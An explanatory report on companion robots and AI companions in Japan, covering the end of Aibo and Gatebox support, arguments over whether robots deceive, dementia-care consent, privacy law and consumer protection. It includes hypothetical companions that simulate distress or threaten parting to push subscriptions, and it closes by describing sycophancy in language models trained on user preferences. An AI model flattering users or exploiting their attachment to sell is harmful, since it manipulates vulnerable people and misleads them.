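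In 2023 Sony launched a "foster parent" programme that lets owners who have "finished living with Aibo" give the robot back. PC Gamer's *Sony Japan is launching a 'foster care program'* reports that it accepts 2018 models whose owners have cancelled the cloud plan. The repaired robots go to medical and nursing facilities, and one now wanders around the ear, nose and throat department of St. Marianna University School of Medicine in Kawasaki, near Tokyo. Manabu Komori, a doctor there, told the Associated Press that it has got reluctant children to let doctors examine them. The programme gives owners a better way to part with the robot than throwing it away, and it moves the robot from a private home to a place where staff are around when people use it.

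On 25 June 2026 Sony announced that it would stop selling Aibo in Japan once stock ran out. The Straits Times' *Sony to end sales of robot pet dog Aibo in Japan* (2026) reported that repairs, parts supply and sales in the United States would continue. By late November, according to the Associated Press, Aibo had sold out and was no longer in production. Sony says that "the aibo business will continue" but has given no details of a new model. One owner wrote on X that they had been in a daze since the announcement and needed to take care that overthinking didn't disrupt their daily life.

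Sony has also promised to keep the cloud plans running, though neither news report mentions an end date. Last time, Sony ended repairs eight years after it ended production. If it did the same for the current model, repairs would end in 2034, but it is not obliged to, and last time it did not have to keep servers running. Some of the owners whom Kamino and colleagues interviewed in 2023 were already stockpiling parts. One of them had chosen Aibo over a real dog because she dreaded losing a pet, and now dreaded the end of product support.

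### Gatebox and Akihiko Kondo

Gatebox, a Tokyo company, sold a tabletop glass cylinder in which an animated character appeared and held simple conversations with the owner. One version featured Hatsune Miku, a virtual pop singer. Akihiko Kondo, who worked at a school, held a wedding ceremony with Miku in November 2018. The marriage had no legal force, but Gatebox had offered customers unofficial certificates of marriage to its characters. The company ended the Miku service in March 2020. Kondo still had the machine but could no longer talk to her through it.

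An original Aibo broke down first, and the lack of official repairs then made the damage permanent. Kondo's device, by contrast, may have been in perfect condition when the service stopped. An engineer with donated parts could not have restored the conversations, because they depended on the company's servers. Owners of the 2018 Aibo are better placed, since the robot can at least still move and bark without the company's service, but they too depend on the maker for its growth. Chatbot users are similarly dependent on a company that can retire the model.

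After the service ended, Kondo still regarded himself as Miku's husband and kept dolls of her. This was possible partly because Miku also exists in songs, concerts and merchandise, which don't depend on any one device. An Aibo whose behavior developed in one household exists nowhere else, so its owner has fewer ways to continue the attachment. But the owner still has a body to repair, donate or bury, whereas Kondo had only an appliance that no longer did what he had bought it for.

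### Who created the norms, and whether they bind anyone

Kamino's wider research found that manufacturers and owners in Japan together created norms for living with robots, according to Tech Briefs' *People, Not Design Features, Make a Robot Social*. On repair and farewell, owners and independent repairers often acted before manufacturers did.

| Practice | Who began it | What obliges anyone to continue |
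|---|---|---|
| Repairing Aibos the maker has abandoned | A-FUN, with robots that owners gave up | Only the agreement for each repair |
| Leaving scratches in place | Owners, whose wishes A-FUN respects | Nothing beyond the customer's instructions |
| Holding a service before dismantling | A-FUN and Ōi | Nothing |
| Passing robots on to new homes | A-FUN, later Sony; Groove X has its own scheme | Nothing, apart from promises to individual donors |
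| Moving memories into a new body | Sharp and Groove X | The terms of service, while the company offers it |
| Arranging care after the owner's death | Owners | Private promises |

All of this is settled practice, but none of it began as law or official guidance. The nearest thing to a binding rule is an ordinary contract. Subscribers to a cloud or repair plan can expect what the terms promise while the plan lasts, but the contract is little help if the company is allowed to decide when the plan ends.

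The informal arrangements have held up better than you might expect. Norimatsu objects to the usual seven years of product support because he thinks the owner should decide when a robot is no longer worth the expense, as the owner of a vintage car does. His company, A-FUN, makes that possible for people who can afford it through a repair membership, similar to health insurance, that lowers the average cost to between about $70 and $100. Sony later set up its own donation scheme, following the example A-FUN had set in response to Sony's withdrawal.

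But A-FUN succeeded because it did not need Sony's permission or servers. A similar repair service for a cloud-connected robot would require the maker to act before leaving the market, for example by giving owners a usable copy of the robot's memories or giving repairers the software to run it without the cloud. Sony's promise to maintain its services is useful, but it only postpones the problem.

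Older owners also worry that the robot will outlive them. Three friends with Aibos have promised to take in one another's robots when one of them dies. A RoBoHoN owner would rather return hers to Sharp than leave it with someone else, because it holds personal information, but she can't bring herself to erase its memory while she is alive. Before agreeing to buy her LOVOT, another owner asked what would happen to it after her death. Its maker, Groove X, told her she could send it back, and she trusts the robot's creators to treat it well, provided the company is still in business.

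## Whether users must be told that the robot does not feel

Most of the owners who sent their Aibos to a temple service knew that the robots were machines. Some philosophers doubt that people fully grasp this. They argue that people find a companion robot comforting only because they are mistaken about it, and that it is therefore wrong to give one to a lonely or confused older person. If they are right, telling users the truth would also take away the comfort.

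### The argument that companion robots deceive

The best-known version comes from Sparrow and Sparrow (2006), in *In the hands of machines?* Robert Sparrow is a philosopher and Linda Sparrow a consultant on aged care, both in Australia. Their reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. Robots cannot feel friendship, love or concern. At most they can simulate them.
2. People who feel that a robot cares for them, and are happier as a result, must therefore be mistaken about it.
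3. The mistake is bad for them, however pleasant, because people want others to love them, not just to believe that others do.
4. A robot that makes people happy only through this mistake does not improve their lives, and in fact harms them.
5. It is wrong to deceive people even to make them happy, because doing so manipulates them instead of respecting them.
6. It is therefore wrong to give robots caring roles in which they can succeed only by deceiving people.

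Sparrow and Sparrow defend the first step by arguing that much of caring depends on sharing human frailty. A robot could imitate the tears of a friend who cries with you, but it would not know what loss is. They accept that this objection would disappear if robots had real feelings. For the third step, they borrow the philosopher Robert Nozick's thought experiment about a machine that could give people a perfect but illusory life. Most people would refuse it, which suggests that they want their friendships to be real as well as pleasant. Sparrow and Sparrow also think that everyone has a duty to see the world as it is, so they consider believing in a robot's friendship a minor moral failure.

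Sherry Turkle of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who studies people's relationships with computers, has a slightly different objection. *Authenticity in the age of digital companions* (Turkle, 2007) describes Ruth, a 72-year-old nursing-home resident whose son had broken off contact with her. Ruth came to think that Paro was as depressed as she was, and comforted herself by stroking and consoling it. Turkle doesn't deny that this comforted Ruth, but objects that Paro understood nothing and that a relationship depends on what both sides feel. In her view, eye contact and signs of attention press "Darwinian buttons", instincts that evolved when only living things behaved this way. Her book *Alone Together* mentions a 74-year-old in a Japanese nursing-home trial of Wandakun, a robot koala from the late 1990s, who spoke of looking into its large eyes.

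People can form a false belief without anyone intending to deceive them. Some people with dementia come to think that a toy doll is a real baby, try to feed it and give up their bed to it, though the toymaker never intended this. The philosopher John Danaher also accepts that deception need not be conscious. In *Robot Betrayal*, he counts Sharkey and Sharkey among the critics who fear counterfeit relationships between people and robots. One of them, the roboticist Noel Sharkey, predicted in 2005 that machines would one day seem to think and feel, but only through "trickery and illusion".

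The argument depends heavily on its second step, which is too strong. Some people benefit from a robot because of something true about it. Jonathan, a 74-year-old in a Massachusetts nursing home, told Turkle's team that he would prefer to discuss his problems with a robot because it "wouldn't criticize" him, which was true. Other benefits, such as the pleasure of holding something soft and heavy, may involve hardly any belief. In the Brisbane trial, participants did not clearly get more pleasure from a working Paro than from a switched-off one, so the robot's apparent emotions probably explain little of that pleasure, though some participants may have taken the motionless seal for a sleeping animal.

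Sparrow and Sparrow allow, in a footnote, that people under no illusion about a robot might still enjoy it. They compare this enjoyment to having an interesting view from the window, and doubt that it would do much lasting good. But some Aibo owners have stayed devoted for years without thinking that the robot was literally alive.

Critics' other main objection to care robots is that care homes short of money will use them to replace staff. That could happen even if every resident understood exactly what Paro was, so disclosure would not prevent it.

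### Three things a user can be wrong about

The debate often treats several different mistakes as one.

A user may not know that the robot is a machine. Someone who thinks Paro is a live seal, for example, may worry that it is hungry or expect it to grow.

A user may know that a robot is a machine but still think it has feelings. Repeatedly reminding Ruth that Paro ran on a battery might not have changed her belief that it was sad. How much this mistake matters depends on what the person wants from the robot. At an exhibition on Darwin in New York, several children told Turkle that if a robot replaced the live Galápagos turtle, visitors would not really need to know. That is reasonable for an animal people only look at, but someone who confides in a robot because she thinks it cares has more reason to want to know that it does not.

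A user may understand the robot well but overlook the interests of the company that made it. An affectionate robot might also collect information for advertisers or encourage its owner to keep paying for a subscription. Danaher suggests asking whose interests the robot's signals serve. He calls this the Cyrano de Bergerac question, after the play in which a woman falls in love with a handsome man whose letters someone else wrote.

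These mistakes need different remedies. A visible charging socket may show that Aibo is a machine, but not where the pictures from its cameras go. Telling users that a robot is a machine can also be incomplete. Remote operators supplied the replies of the talking robot BOCCO emo, so the most important thing to disclose was that a person was listening.

### Why a display of emotion need not be a lie

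One reply to the critics is that people can join in a pretence without being fooled. Coeckelbergh (2017), in *How to describe and evaluate "deception" phenomena*, compares the illusions that technology creates to stage magic. The designer and the user perform the illusion together, much as a magician needs an audience willing to go along with the trick. This comparison fits the Aibo owners well, but it fits much less well when the user doesn't know there is a performance.

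Mark Coeckelbergh, a philosopher of technology, had earlier examined the charge of deception in *Are emotional robots deceptive?* He points out that a robot does not intend to deceive anyone, and that its designers usually just want it to be easy to interact with. He asks why it should matter that a robot's emotions are artificial when people happily respond to invented characters in films. He also questions the distinction between what a robot is and how it appears. It appears to an engineer as a machine and to its owner as a companion, and he sees no obvious reason to give either appearance priority.

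That last step goes too far. A care worker who sees Paro as a machine knows that it will stop when its battery runs down and that nobody has to feed it, but a resident who sees only a seal can't predict either. So the resident is wrong about something, even if her experience of Paro as a companion is real.

Coeckelbergh is more persuasive about when to correct people. He notes that philosophers who insist on telling happy users that they are deluded can be as paternalistic as those who give people robots for their own good. He would make an exception for someone whose love of a robot led them to reject all human company. He also advises designers to avoid features that make a robot seem deceptive if they want people to trust it.

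Danaher defends robots' displays of emotion with a theory he calls "ethical behaviourism". You can't look inside your partner's mind, so you judge whether they love you from what they say and do. Danaher would apply the same standard to robots. If a robot consistently shows affection in all the ways a friend would, people are justified in treating its affection as genuine. This is a claim about evidence and leaves open what the robot really is. He doesn't think the lack of a biological brain should outweigh good behavioural evidence. Some people lack much of the usual brain tissue but behave normally, and nobody doubts that they have feelings.

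By this standard, Paro's affection is at best very incomplete, since it can cry and blink but can't help a friend in trouble. Danaher would call it unsophisticated, not false. But there is also evidence about how these robots came to behave as they do. Sony's engineers wrote software that makes Aibo approach its owner when a stored value for affection is high, which explains the behaviour without any feeling. No similar design record exists for a dog. If an owner asks whether such a robot loves them, the honest answer is still "no, as far as anyone can tell".

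Luisa Damiano and Paul Dumouchel ask whether a robot can coordinate emotionally with people, rather than whether it has emotions. They reject the charge that emotional robots deceive people. As Danaher summarises their account, people react to emotional cues before they interpret them, so the reaction doesn't depend on a false belief. This may well be true of someone's first smile at a robot seal, but it is less convincing if, after months of such reactions, she believes the seal would miss her.

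### Comfort in late dementia

When someone has severe dementia, comfort may matter more than accuracy. *The use of deception in dementia-care robots* (Cox, Cheong and Ooi, 2023) reports that care workers often use misdirection and white lies to provide necessary care, and asks whether robots should do the same to limit distress. A resident who hears the truth about a painful subject may be upset, forget the conversation and be upset again when told the next day. If it is acceptable to evade a resident's questions about her dead husband out of kindness, it would be odd to insist on telling her that a toy seal has no feelings.

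Guidance on robots is often stricter than the general ethics of dementia care. Sweden's medical ethics council, for example, says that patients should not be led to believe that a robot has abilities it lacks. A strict rule has some advantages for robots. A care worker who tells a white lie can see how the person reacts and change course, whereas a manufacturer designs one illusion for thousands of people it will never meet.

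The supposed duty to see the world accurately has little force for someone who can no longer do so. Nozick's argument is harder to dismiss, because a person can have an interest in real friendship even if she can't tell it from an imitation. In *Robots in aged care*, Sparrow (2015) develops this point by considering the objective elements of a good life instead of happiness. His argument is a strong reason to keep visiting a resident with dementia, but a weak reason to interrupt her while she strokes Paro to explain that it is a robot.

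A comforting illusion can also become a burden. Someone who thinks a doll is a baby may lose sleep looking after it, and someone who thinks Paro is alive may fear that it has died when its battery runs out. If the belief was left alone for the person's comfort, their comfort is now a reason to correct it or to remove the robot gently.

### What users seem to believe

It is difficult to tell from people's behaviour what they think a robot is. *Comparison of Verbal and Emotional Responses of Elderly People with Mild/Moderate Dementia* found that residents talked more to Paro than to a stuffed lion. This is good evidence that Paro interested them, but it hardly shows that anyone thought it was a seal. People also talk to cars, and a toy that doesn't respond is less interesting to talk to, whatever they believe about it.

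Some people with dementia seem to take Paro for an animal. Shoesmith and colleagues (2024), in *Using PARO, a robotic seal, to support people living with dementia*, observed patients using it in inpatient dementia care. They list seeing the robot as a live being, along with memories and physical contact, among the ways it appears to help. If they are right, the second step of Sparrow and Sparrow's argument is true of some patients, and correcting those patients could remove part of the benefit. However, the study was small and observational, and it is unclear how common the belief is.

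Eriko, a 75-year-old resident of a public nursing home in Tokyo, talked to the robot Pepper up to three times a day. She said that it felt alive to her, though she knew that it wasn't biologically alive. It looked human and answered her questions, which made it seem "at least somewhat real". She was fond of Pepper, hoped that "he" liked her back, and would miss him if the home took him away. She would have learned nothing from a notice saying that Pepper was a robot. But she was unsure whether it could like her, and an honest explanation might have changed her mind about that.

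An experiment with children suggests that telling users a robot does not feel might not change their feelings toward it. In 2001, Turkle and her colleagues introduced 30 children aged 5 to 13 to Cog, a humanoid robot at MIT. The children treated Cog as a creature with needs, and tried to comfort it because one of its arms was broken. Cog's main developer then spent about half an hour showing each child how it tracked eyes, followed movement and imitated people, including the long list of instructions on a screen that controlled it. Within minutes, the children were competing for Cog's attention again.

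This could mean that disclosure doesn't work, or that the children had never been deceived, since they remained fond of Cog after learning the truth. The experiment can't show which is right, because playing with Cog doesn't reveal what a child believed about it. Turkle compares the children to people who see a brain scan of someone they know and go on relating to that person as before, though a person, unlike a robot, has feelings. Either way, the result suggests that warmth towards a robot is a poor test of whether someone has understood an explanation. The children were also in an exciting laboratory, and may differ from an 80-year-old who has lived with a robot for years.

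van Maris, Zook and colleagues (2020), in *Designing Ethical Social Robots*, tested emotional displays with older adults in retirement villages. The participants met a robot eight times over four weeks, and its behaviour was either emotional or neutral. The difference did not clearly affect how attached they became or how readily they accepted the robot. This is mildly reassuring, but the robot was there to teach them things, and its makers had not designed it to be loved.

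### What Japanese homes and owners do

In Japan, people usually learn that a companion robot is a machine by seeing it treated as one. Shops sell it as a robot, and care workers charge it and put it away. Much of the pretence involves these same signs that it is a machine. Paro's charger, for example, looks like a baby's dummy and goes in its mouth, but a competent adult can see that this is a joke and that Paro is a machine.

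Staff also join in. The Tokyo nurse who sat with residents while they held Paro helped make it a companion for the group. Eriko's nursing home let residents talk to Pepper individually, but only in common rooms such as the living room, where staff and other residents could see them. This kind of staff support is not unique to Japan. *The Woman with the Dog* (Felding and colleagues, 2024) found that pet robots in a Danish nursing home needed "care and tinkering" before they became part of life there.

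Fieldworkers in Japan have reported little about what staff say when a resident asks whether the robot is alive. There is no sign of a standard answer, and workers probably improvise. Staff at Sakura disagreed about whether Paro was good for Ito, so she might well have heard different answers on different shifts.

Staff seem to have settled on neither hiding that the robot is a machine nor repeatedly pointing it out. It is hard to say whether they would lie outright to protect the illusion. When a resident asks, it would be sensible to find out why before answering. Staff can tell a curious resident that Paro is a robot, and the resident may be delighted by how it works. A resident who is frightened that Paro is ill may need to hear that it is all right and doesn't need feeding, which is also true. Shoesmith and colleagues recommend a similar approach for Paro sessions in general, with a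 skilled facilitator who follows the patient's lead.

### Where the practice fails

A shared pretence requires both people to know that they are pretending. Once a resident can't keep in mind that Paro is a machine, a care worker who talks to it as if it were alive is maintaining an illusion on her behalf. That can be kind, but the worker is then responsible for noticing when the illusion starts to cause harm. Who may consent to it for her is a separate question. The practice is hardest to justify when the resident is alone with the robot, as Ito was in her room.

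Knowing that the robot is a machine is not always enough either. The nursing-home resident who seemed to feel that RoBoHoN was on her side against other residents could have known that it was a small plastic humanoid. To correct her harmful belief about its loyalty, someone would have had to talk to her about what the robot could and couldn't feel.

Relatives can also be mistaken about the robot. Turkle found that many families were more comfortable leaving an elderly parent with a robot than in front of a wall or a television. If they conclude that Paro is meeting the parent's need for company, they may visit less, which can harm even a resident who has no illusions about Paro herself.

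The practice offers the least protection when the illusion of feeling helps to sell something. Pepper's buyers, most of them presumably capable adults, could see that it was a robot, but that did not correct SoftBank's claims about its emotional abilities. For a care home choosing between machines, such exaggeration could matter more than whether a resident thinks Paro is a seal.

Aibo is a harder case because Sony sells its cloud plan openly. Charging attached owners for the plan is not necessarily deceptive, and they may consider it good value. But suppose a company programmed a robot to whimper more as its subscription was about to expire. Owners would know that the robot was a machine, and might even know that it felt nothing, but the simulated distress would still pressure them to renew.

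Danaher would call concealment of this kind betrayal if it worked against the owner's interests. He argues that a company that markets a robot as a friend should accept the duties of loyalty that people expect of friends, including the duty not to use the relationship secretly for someone else's benefit. As an alternative, he considers treating the company like a lawyer or trustee, who must put the client's interests first. Either standard would require much more than saying that the robot has no feelings. The company would have to explain what the robot records, who receives the information, and whether any of its displays of affection or distress are designed to make the owner spend money. Even owners and care workers who understand the pretence can't work this out themselves, because only the company knows the answers.

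## How users with dementia, people living alone and buyers are protected

Users need protection that doesn't depend on working out why a robot whimpers, since only the company may know. The rules written for robots, such as the ISO safety standard and the subsidy conditions, mainly concern physical safety, productivity and staffing. General rules cover consent, recorded data and unfair selling, but lawmakers designed them with patients, databases and human salespeople in mind. Many of these rules help a confused user only if someone else notices a problem, which is much more likely in a care home than in a private home.

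### Consent when a resident has dementia

Care workers don't normally need signed consent from anyone to put Paro on a resident's lap. Even people with severe dementia can often show whether they want the robot seal by stroking it or pushing it away, which is a reasonable safeguard for a 15-minute session. It protects residents much less against attachment. Ito, the Sakura resident who took Paro to her room, would presumably have accepted it every time, but someone who welcomes the robot every day hasn't thereby agreed to lose it later.

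Staff may also ask the family, but no Japanese law allows relatives to consent to medical treatment for an adult patient. Awata and colleagues (2026) surveyed doctors, nurses and other staff at a large Tokyo hospital for *Research to Promote the Protection of the Rights and Interests of Older People with Dementia Living Alone*, a set of 14 studies funded by the health ministry. Of those who answered, 86% wrongly believed that the law recognised family consent. Using the robot seal Paro in a day room isn't medical treatment, so the finding applies only loosely, but care workers who think relatives can authorise an operation will probably let them decide about Paro too.

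A daughter may know that her mother has always hated furry animals, which is a good reason to ask her. But she may also have her own reason to want the robot, if it would make her feel less guilty about rarely visiting. Her opinion is useful evidence of what her mother would want, but it shouldn't outweigh her mother pushing the robot away.

A family court can appoint a guardian after a relative, the municipality or another eligible person applies. The guardian can then manage the person's property, sign contracts for her and cancel contracts she makes alone, except for everyday purchases. The guardian should therefore be able to cancel the purchase of a LOVOT, though a cheap monthly subscription might count as an everyday purchase. The person need not lose her robot when she is placed under guardianship, because a contract term that lets a company cancel solely for that reason is void. But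 a guardian can't consent to medical treatment, and is unlikely to be present when staff decide how long a resident spends with Paro.

Awata and colleagues also surveyed the coordinators who organise local dementia support. Of those who had helped older people with dementia living alone, 28.2% had met someone who needed guardianship or similar support but had not received it.

Research follows the most formal procedure, in which an ethics board reviews the plan before researchers recruit anyone. Under Japan's official guidelines for medical research, a suitable representative can consent for someone who lacks capacity, but researchers should still seek the person's own agreement as far as she can give it. The board can also ask what will happen when the robot is removed. This question matters because one nursing-home resident screamed more after researchers took away her RoBoHoN.

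An ethics board has to approve a robot's use only when it is part of research, however risky the robot is. If a care home buys the same robot after a trial and nobody collects data, no approval is needed, even though a resident can become just as attached to it.

People with dementia can also receive care without their consent in their own homes. Awata and colleagues studied 198 people with dementia who were visited by nurses at home, and 35.9% of these people lived alone. They found that 34.8% had received care without consent and 5.6% had been physically restrained. For those living alone, care without consent often meant locks, key boxes or someone else taking charge of their money and documents. A monitoring robot that a worried son installs without asking would be another example. Such measures may be necessary for safety, but they mean that people who live alone don't necessarily decide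 what happens in their homes.

### What the robot records

Japan's Act on the Protection of Personal Information applies when a business handles information that can identify a living person, including such information recorded by a robot's camera or microphone. The business must specify what it will use the information for, use it only for that purpose and store it securely. It needs consent to collect sensitive information such as medical history and, with some exceptions, to pass personal data to a third party. People can ask to see what a company holds about them, and the Personal Information Protection Commission supervises compliance.

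Those categories fit a companion robot imperfectly. A pulse reading from a bed sensor may not count as sensitive if nobody took it as part of medical care, even though months of readings could reveal a lot about someone's health. A son or a care home may accept the terms instead of the person on camera. Companies should ask a legal representative for consent when someone under guardianship can't judge the consequences of giving it, but this doesn't help a confused person who has no representative.

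A robot may also record information about people who never agreed to it. Zhong and Schmiedel (2025), in *Which Values Matter to Socially Assistive Robots in Elder Care Settings?*, point out that nursing-home residents might reveal private information about their relatives. For example, a resident who tells a robot about her son's divorce gives the company his private information as well as her own.

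Sayuri Suwa, a nursing professor at Chiba University, and her colleagues have asked people what they would accept from care robots at home. *Developing a model to explain users ethical perceptions* (2024) used responses from 528 people in Japan, 296 in Ireland and 180 in Finland to connect views on using these robots with concerns such as privacy. When the group published the study, Chiba University (2023) quoted Suwa as saying that users and developers had not discussed privacy or the proper use of data from care robots.

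The group's latest survey, published in January 2026, covered 4,890 older people, relatives, care workers and developers, but the results come from only about a quarter of them: 1,122 actual or potential users and 83 developers. According to Chiba University, about 80% of users would share information such as vital signs and voice data with health professionals for research, but only 40% to 50% would share it with robot companies. Developers were mainly concerned about safety and privacy. Among those who favoured using robots, both developers and users considered protecting privacy important.

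The gap of 30 to 40 percentage points matters because users often can't share data with one recipient without sharing it with the other. If a robot uploads voice recordings to its maker's servers, a nurse can hear them only after the company has them. People who would gladly share recordings with the nurse may therefore have to share them with the company, which they trust less.

These answers are only a rough guide to companion robots. People were mostly imagining a robot, and those who reply to a survey about robots may be unusually interested in them. The questionnaire for *A comparative study to elucidate factors explaining willingness to use home-care robots* also defined "home-care robot" broadly enough to include systems that monitor older people and their surroundings. Someone might accept a sensor that detects falls but object to a robot dog that records them at dinner.

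Good design can protect people who will never read a privacy policy. Zhong and Schmiedel describe a study in which medical staff and caregivers disagreed about using a robot's camera to detect falls in a bathroom. The medical staff were concerned about dignity and wanted filming to stop when the older person asked, while the caregivers thought they needed to watch to do their job. The researchers then designed software that analyses the position of the person's joints and doesn't store the camera images. Doing the same for conversation is harder, because a companion that remembers what its user said has to keep some record of it.

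### When a seller exploits a buyer's feelings

Japan's Consumer Contract Act lets people cancel contracts made because of certain unfair sales methods. Parliament added several methods to the list in 2018. According to the Consumer Affairs Agency's *Legal System Planning*, the revision took account of plans to lower the age of adulthood, which would let younger people sign contracts without their parents' consent. Two of the additions, exploiting a buyer's romantic feelings and exploiting loss of judgement due to ageing, are particularly relevant to companion products.

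The agency's leaflet, *The booklet of Consumer Contract Act* (2019), illustrates the first with a romance scam. A buyer falls in love with a man on social media. He invites the buyer to a jewellery exhibition and says their relationship can't continue unless the buyer purchases jewellery from him.

Now suppose a 78-year-old widow with early dementia talks every evening to a character in a phone app. One night the character tells her they will have to part unless she subscribes to a plan costing 5,000 yen a month, and she agrees. The table compares the two cases using the conditions in Japanese Law Translation's *Consumer Contract Act* (2000), the government's English version of the current law.

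| Condition for cancelling | Jewellery seller | Companion app |
|---|---|---|
| The buyer has little life experience | Arguable at any age | Arguable, perhaps because such software is new to her |
| The buyer has romantic or other warm feelings for the seller | Yes | Yes for the character, but probably not for the company |
| The buyer wrongly thinks the feelings are mutual | Yes | Only if she thinks the character can feel |
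| The seller knows this and takes advantage of it | Yes | Possibly not, if no employee has read the conversations |
| The seller says the relationship will fail without the contract | Yes | Yes |

The widow would also have to show that the pressure overwhelmed her and led her to sign. Her age doesn't disqualify her, since the booklet states that older people can lack the relevant experience. The use of software doesn't necessarily disqualify her either. Emiko Maruyama (2026) argues in *Consumer Decision-Making and the Challenges for Consumer Law in Digital and AI Environments* that existing law can apply to unfair selling by a company's AI if the other conditions are met.

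Knowledge is the hardest of those conditions to meet. Maruyama, a law professor at Keio University, told a government advisory panel in August 2026 that the rules assume a person who knowingly exploits a buyer face to face, and are hard to apply flexibly. The widow's lawyer could argue that the company should count as knowing what its system has stored, especially if it designed the system to detect affection. A court might accept this, but the argument is untested, and she would be suing to recover a few thousand yen a month.

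The condition about mutual feelings also means that disclosure can remove a buyer's protection. If the company has clearly explained that the character feels nothing, and she understands this, she isn't mistaken and the rule no longer protects her, even though she may still be so attached that the threat of losing the character gets her to buy.

The rule is also hard to apply to subscriptions. In the romance scam, the man could keep seeing the buyer without selling any jewellery, but a paid companion service may really end if its user doesn't renew. "We will have to part" can then be an accurate, if manipulative, description of the contract. A court would be unlikely to let everyone who receives an ordinary renewal notice cancel. A robot that only whimpers when its plan is about to expire is probably even less likely to be covered, because it hasn't told its owner anything.

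The rule on ageing applies when ageing or illness has greatly reduced a buyer's judgement and she is excessively worried about keeping her present way of life. For the rule to apply, the seller must also know this, play on her fears and tell her without good reason that she can't maintain that life unless she signs. The rule doesn't require inexperience or affection. The booklet's example is a salesman who tells an older person that she will struggle unless she buys a flat as an investment.

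This rule would fit a companion that told a confused user she would end up in a nursing home unless she bought its premium health plan. It fits the widow's case less well, because early dementia may not have impaired her judgement enough for the rule to apply, and the character threatened her with separation, not poverty or illness. It would also still be hard to prove what the company knew.

A more ordinary rule may be more useful. A buyer can cancel if she relied on something untrue that the seller said about an important matter, such as a product's quality or price. She doesn't have to prove that the seller knew it was untrue. If the character wrongly told the widow that a doctor would monitor her conversations, she would have a much simpler case than one based on its declarations of love.

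The other rule covers excessive purchases. The booklet describes a company that sold dozens of kimonos to an older woman who lived alone and rarely went out. The rule applies only if the seller knew that the amount was far above normal for that buyer, and earlier purchases of the same kind count towards the total. A company that sells outfits for a virtual character has the user's purchase history, so it should be easier to prove that the company knew how much she had bought, but it is less clear how many virtual outfits are normal.

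A buyer has one year to cancel from the time she is free of the influence and able to reconsider, and no more than five years from signing. She may also have difficulty if the seller and the companion's maker are different companies. The Act covers intermediaries that a seller has commissioned, but Maruyama notes that this provision was also written with human intermediaries in mind. Maruyama sees another gap when someone asks an AI for advice without intending to buy anything and it steers them towards a product. Cooling-off periods, which let customers withdraw from door-to-door and telephone sales without giving a reason, don't apply to online purchases.

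Consumer law focuses on the signing of a contract, but a user may become attached to a companion months later, and can become dependent on it without buying anything more. Maruyama suggests that lawmakers consider requiring companies to take some care of users during a continuing relationship with an AI. She thinks this requirement is easier to justify as protection against manipulation than against dependence in general, because for dependence the state would have to explain why it intervenes here and not with other habits that people find hard to stop.

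At present, businesses need only try to give customers suitable information, taking account of what they know about each person's age, health and experience. The Consumer Affairs Agency publishes a guide to dealing with customers who have dementia, listed under *Study on consumer problems/solutions for older people with cognitive impairment*. A study group at the agency has discussed a new right to cancel a contract that has serious consequences if the buyer was unable to judge it properly. This would help someone with dementia more directly than the rule on romance, but a small monthly payment might not count as a serious consequence.

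### Who notices a problem

Local consumer centres received about 970,000 requests for help in 2025, according to Jiji Press' *Consultations about Social Media Top 100,000 in 2025* (2026). People aged 65 or over accounted for 33.1% of the roughly 900,000 requests in 2024, or about 298,000, according to *Consumer Harm among Older People* by the lawyer Maki Okuno (2026).

A much smaller group consists of older people whom the centres judge unable to make proper decisions because of dementia or another condition. Nippon.com's *Seniors with Dementia Increasingly Targets of Sales Scams in Japan* reports 10,020 such cases in 2025, the fifth straight annual increase and the most since 2013. Door-to-door and telephone sales made up 45.2% of them. The cases cover all kinds of goods and services, so they show how people with dementia come to get help but not how often companion products harm them.

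The person affected contacted the centre in only 25.8% of the 10,020 cases. Among older people in general, the share is 82.9%, according to Okuno. Someone with dementia usually needs another person to notice the problem, and those without such a person may never be counted. The true number of problems is therefore probably much higher than 10,020.

Care home staff can notice if a resident stops eating without Paro or keeps receiving parcels. The home usually buys the robot, so the resident doesn't risk her own money. The Consumer Contract Act doesn't cover this purchase because the home is a business, but a business is better able to protect its interests. A resident with her own phone is more exposed, because staff may not know what she says to an app or what she pays for it.

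Far fewer people see what happens in a private home. Awata and colleagues estimate that 551,000 older people with dementia were living alone in 2022. They also analysed what care managers in Tokyo had written about aggressive door-to-door selling to such people. The care managers tended to discover the problem afterwards, when a client's circumstances had changed or newspapers, food and bedding had begun to pile up. A subscription to a companion would leave no such pile for a visitor to notice. Clients avoided a loss only when another person or an official service stepped in.

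Japan mainly tries to deal with this through local watch-over networks. *Main Initiatives under the Basic Plan on Dementia* (Consumer Affairs Agency, 2026) describes how these networks bring together care workers, welfare volunteers, police, banks, post offices and delivery companies. A home helper, bank clerk or courier who notices something unusual can alert the consumer centre. Members of a formal network can share the necessary personal information under an exception to the privacy law and draw up lists of people to watch over.

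The networks work best when a purchase involves a visit, a cash withdrawal or a delivery. Someone might notice a robot arriving in a large box, but an app can charge a credit card without anyone in the network seeing it. Japan's Consumer Commission (2025), which advises the government, warns in its report on a "paradigm shift" in consumer law that people increasingly deal with businesses alone and get into trouble that those around them hardly notice. It recommends treating every consumer as vulnerable in some way, instead of assuming that well-informed people can look after themselves.

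Even when relatives find out, they may be unable to prove that the person lacked judgement on the day she signed. In its research on consumer problems and cognitive impairment, the Consumer Affairs Agency (2023) gives this as a reason some disputes are hard to resolve. A companion app's stored conversations could be unusually good evidence of the user's confusion and of what the company could have known. The user or an authorised representative can ask the company for her data, if someone knows the app exists and the company has not deleted the conversations.

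## What language-model companions do differently

A companion's software routinely feeds stored conversations, the same ones that could help a user in a dispute, back into the language model. Unlike Paro, the companion can therefore ask about something the user mentioned last week, such as a hospital appointment.

### How a companion produces a reply

De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024) built a simple companion called Jessie on an early OpenAI model for the experiments in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*. Jessie's personality came from a few sentences of ordinary English describing a creative and interesting companion who "can talk nonstop for hours". The model continued the conversation in a way that fitted this description, without behavioural rules like those Sony's engineers wrote for Aibo.

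The model stores nothing between replies, so the software has to send it the earlier conversation each time. For one version of Jessie, the software sent the last 40 messages with every request. If Jessie had claimed in those messages to own a dog, the model could stay consistent with that claim. Commercial companions often keep a longer record as well. The software saves facts about the user, searches them when a new message arrives, and adds the relevant ones to the text the model receives.

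Suppose a woman tells a companion app in May that her sister has stopped phoning, and in June types that she has had a bad day. If the software finds the note about the sister, the model's reply can include a question about whether the sister has called, and the companion will seem to have been thinking about it. If the search fails, the same model will produce a kind but general reply.

The company has already trained the model, first to predict text and then to produce more of the kinds of replies that people prefer when they compare or rate them. People often like replies that are warm and take their side, so the model learns to agree with users more than it should, even if no one writes a rule telling it to flatter them. Researchers call this *sycophancy*.

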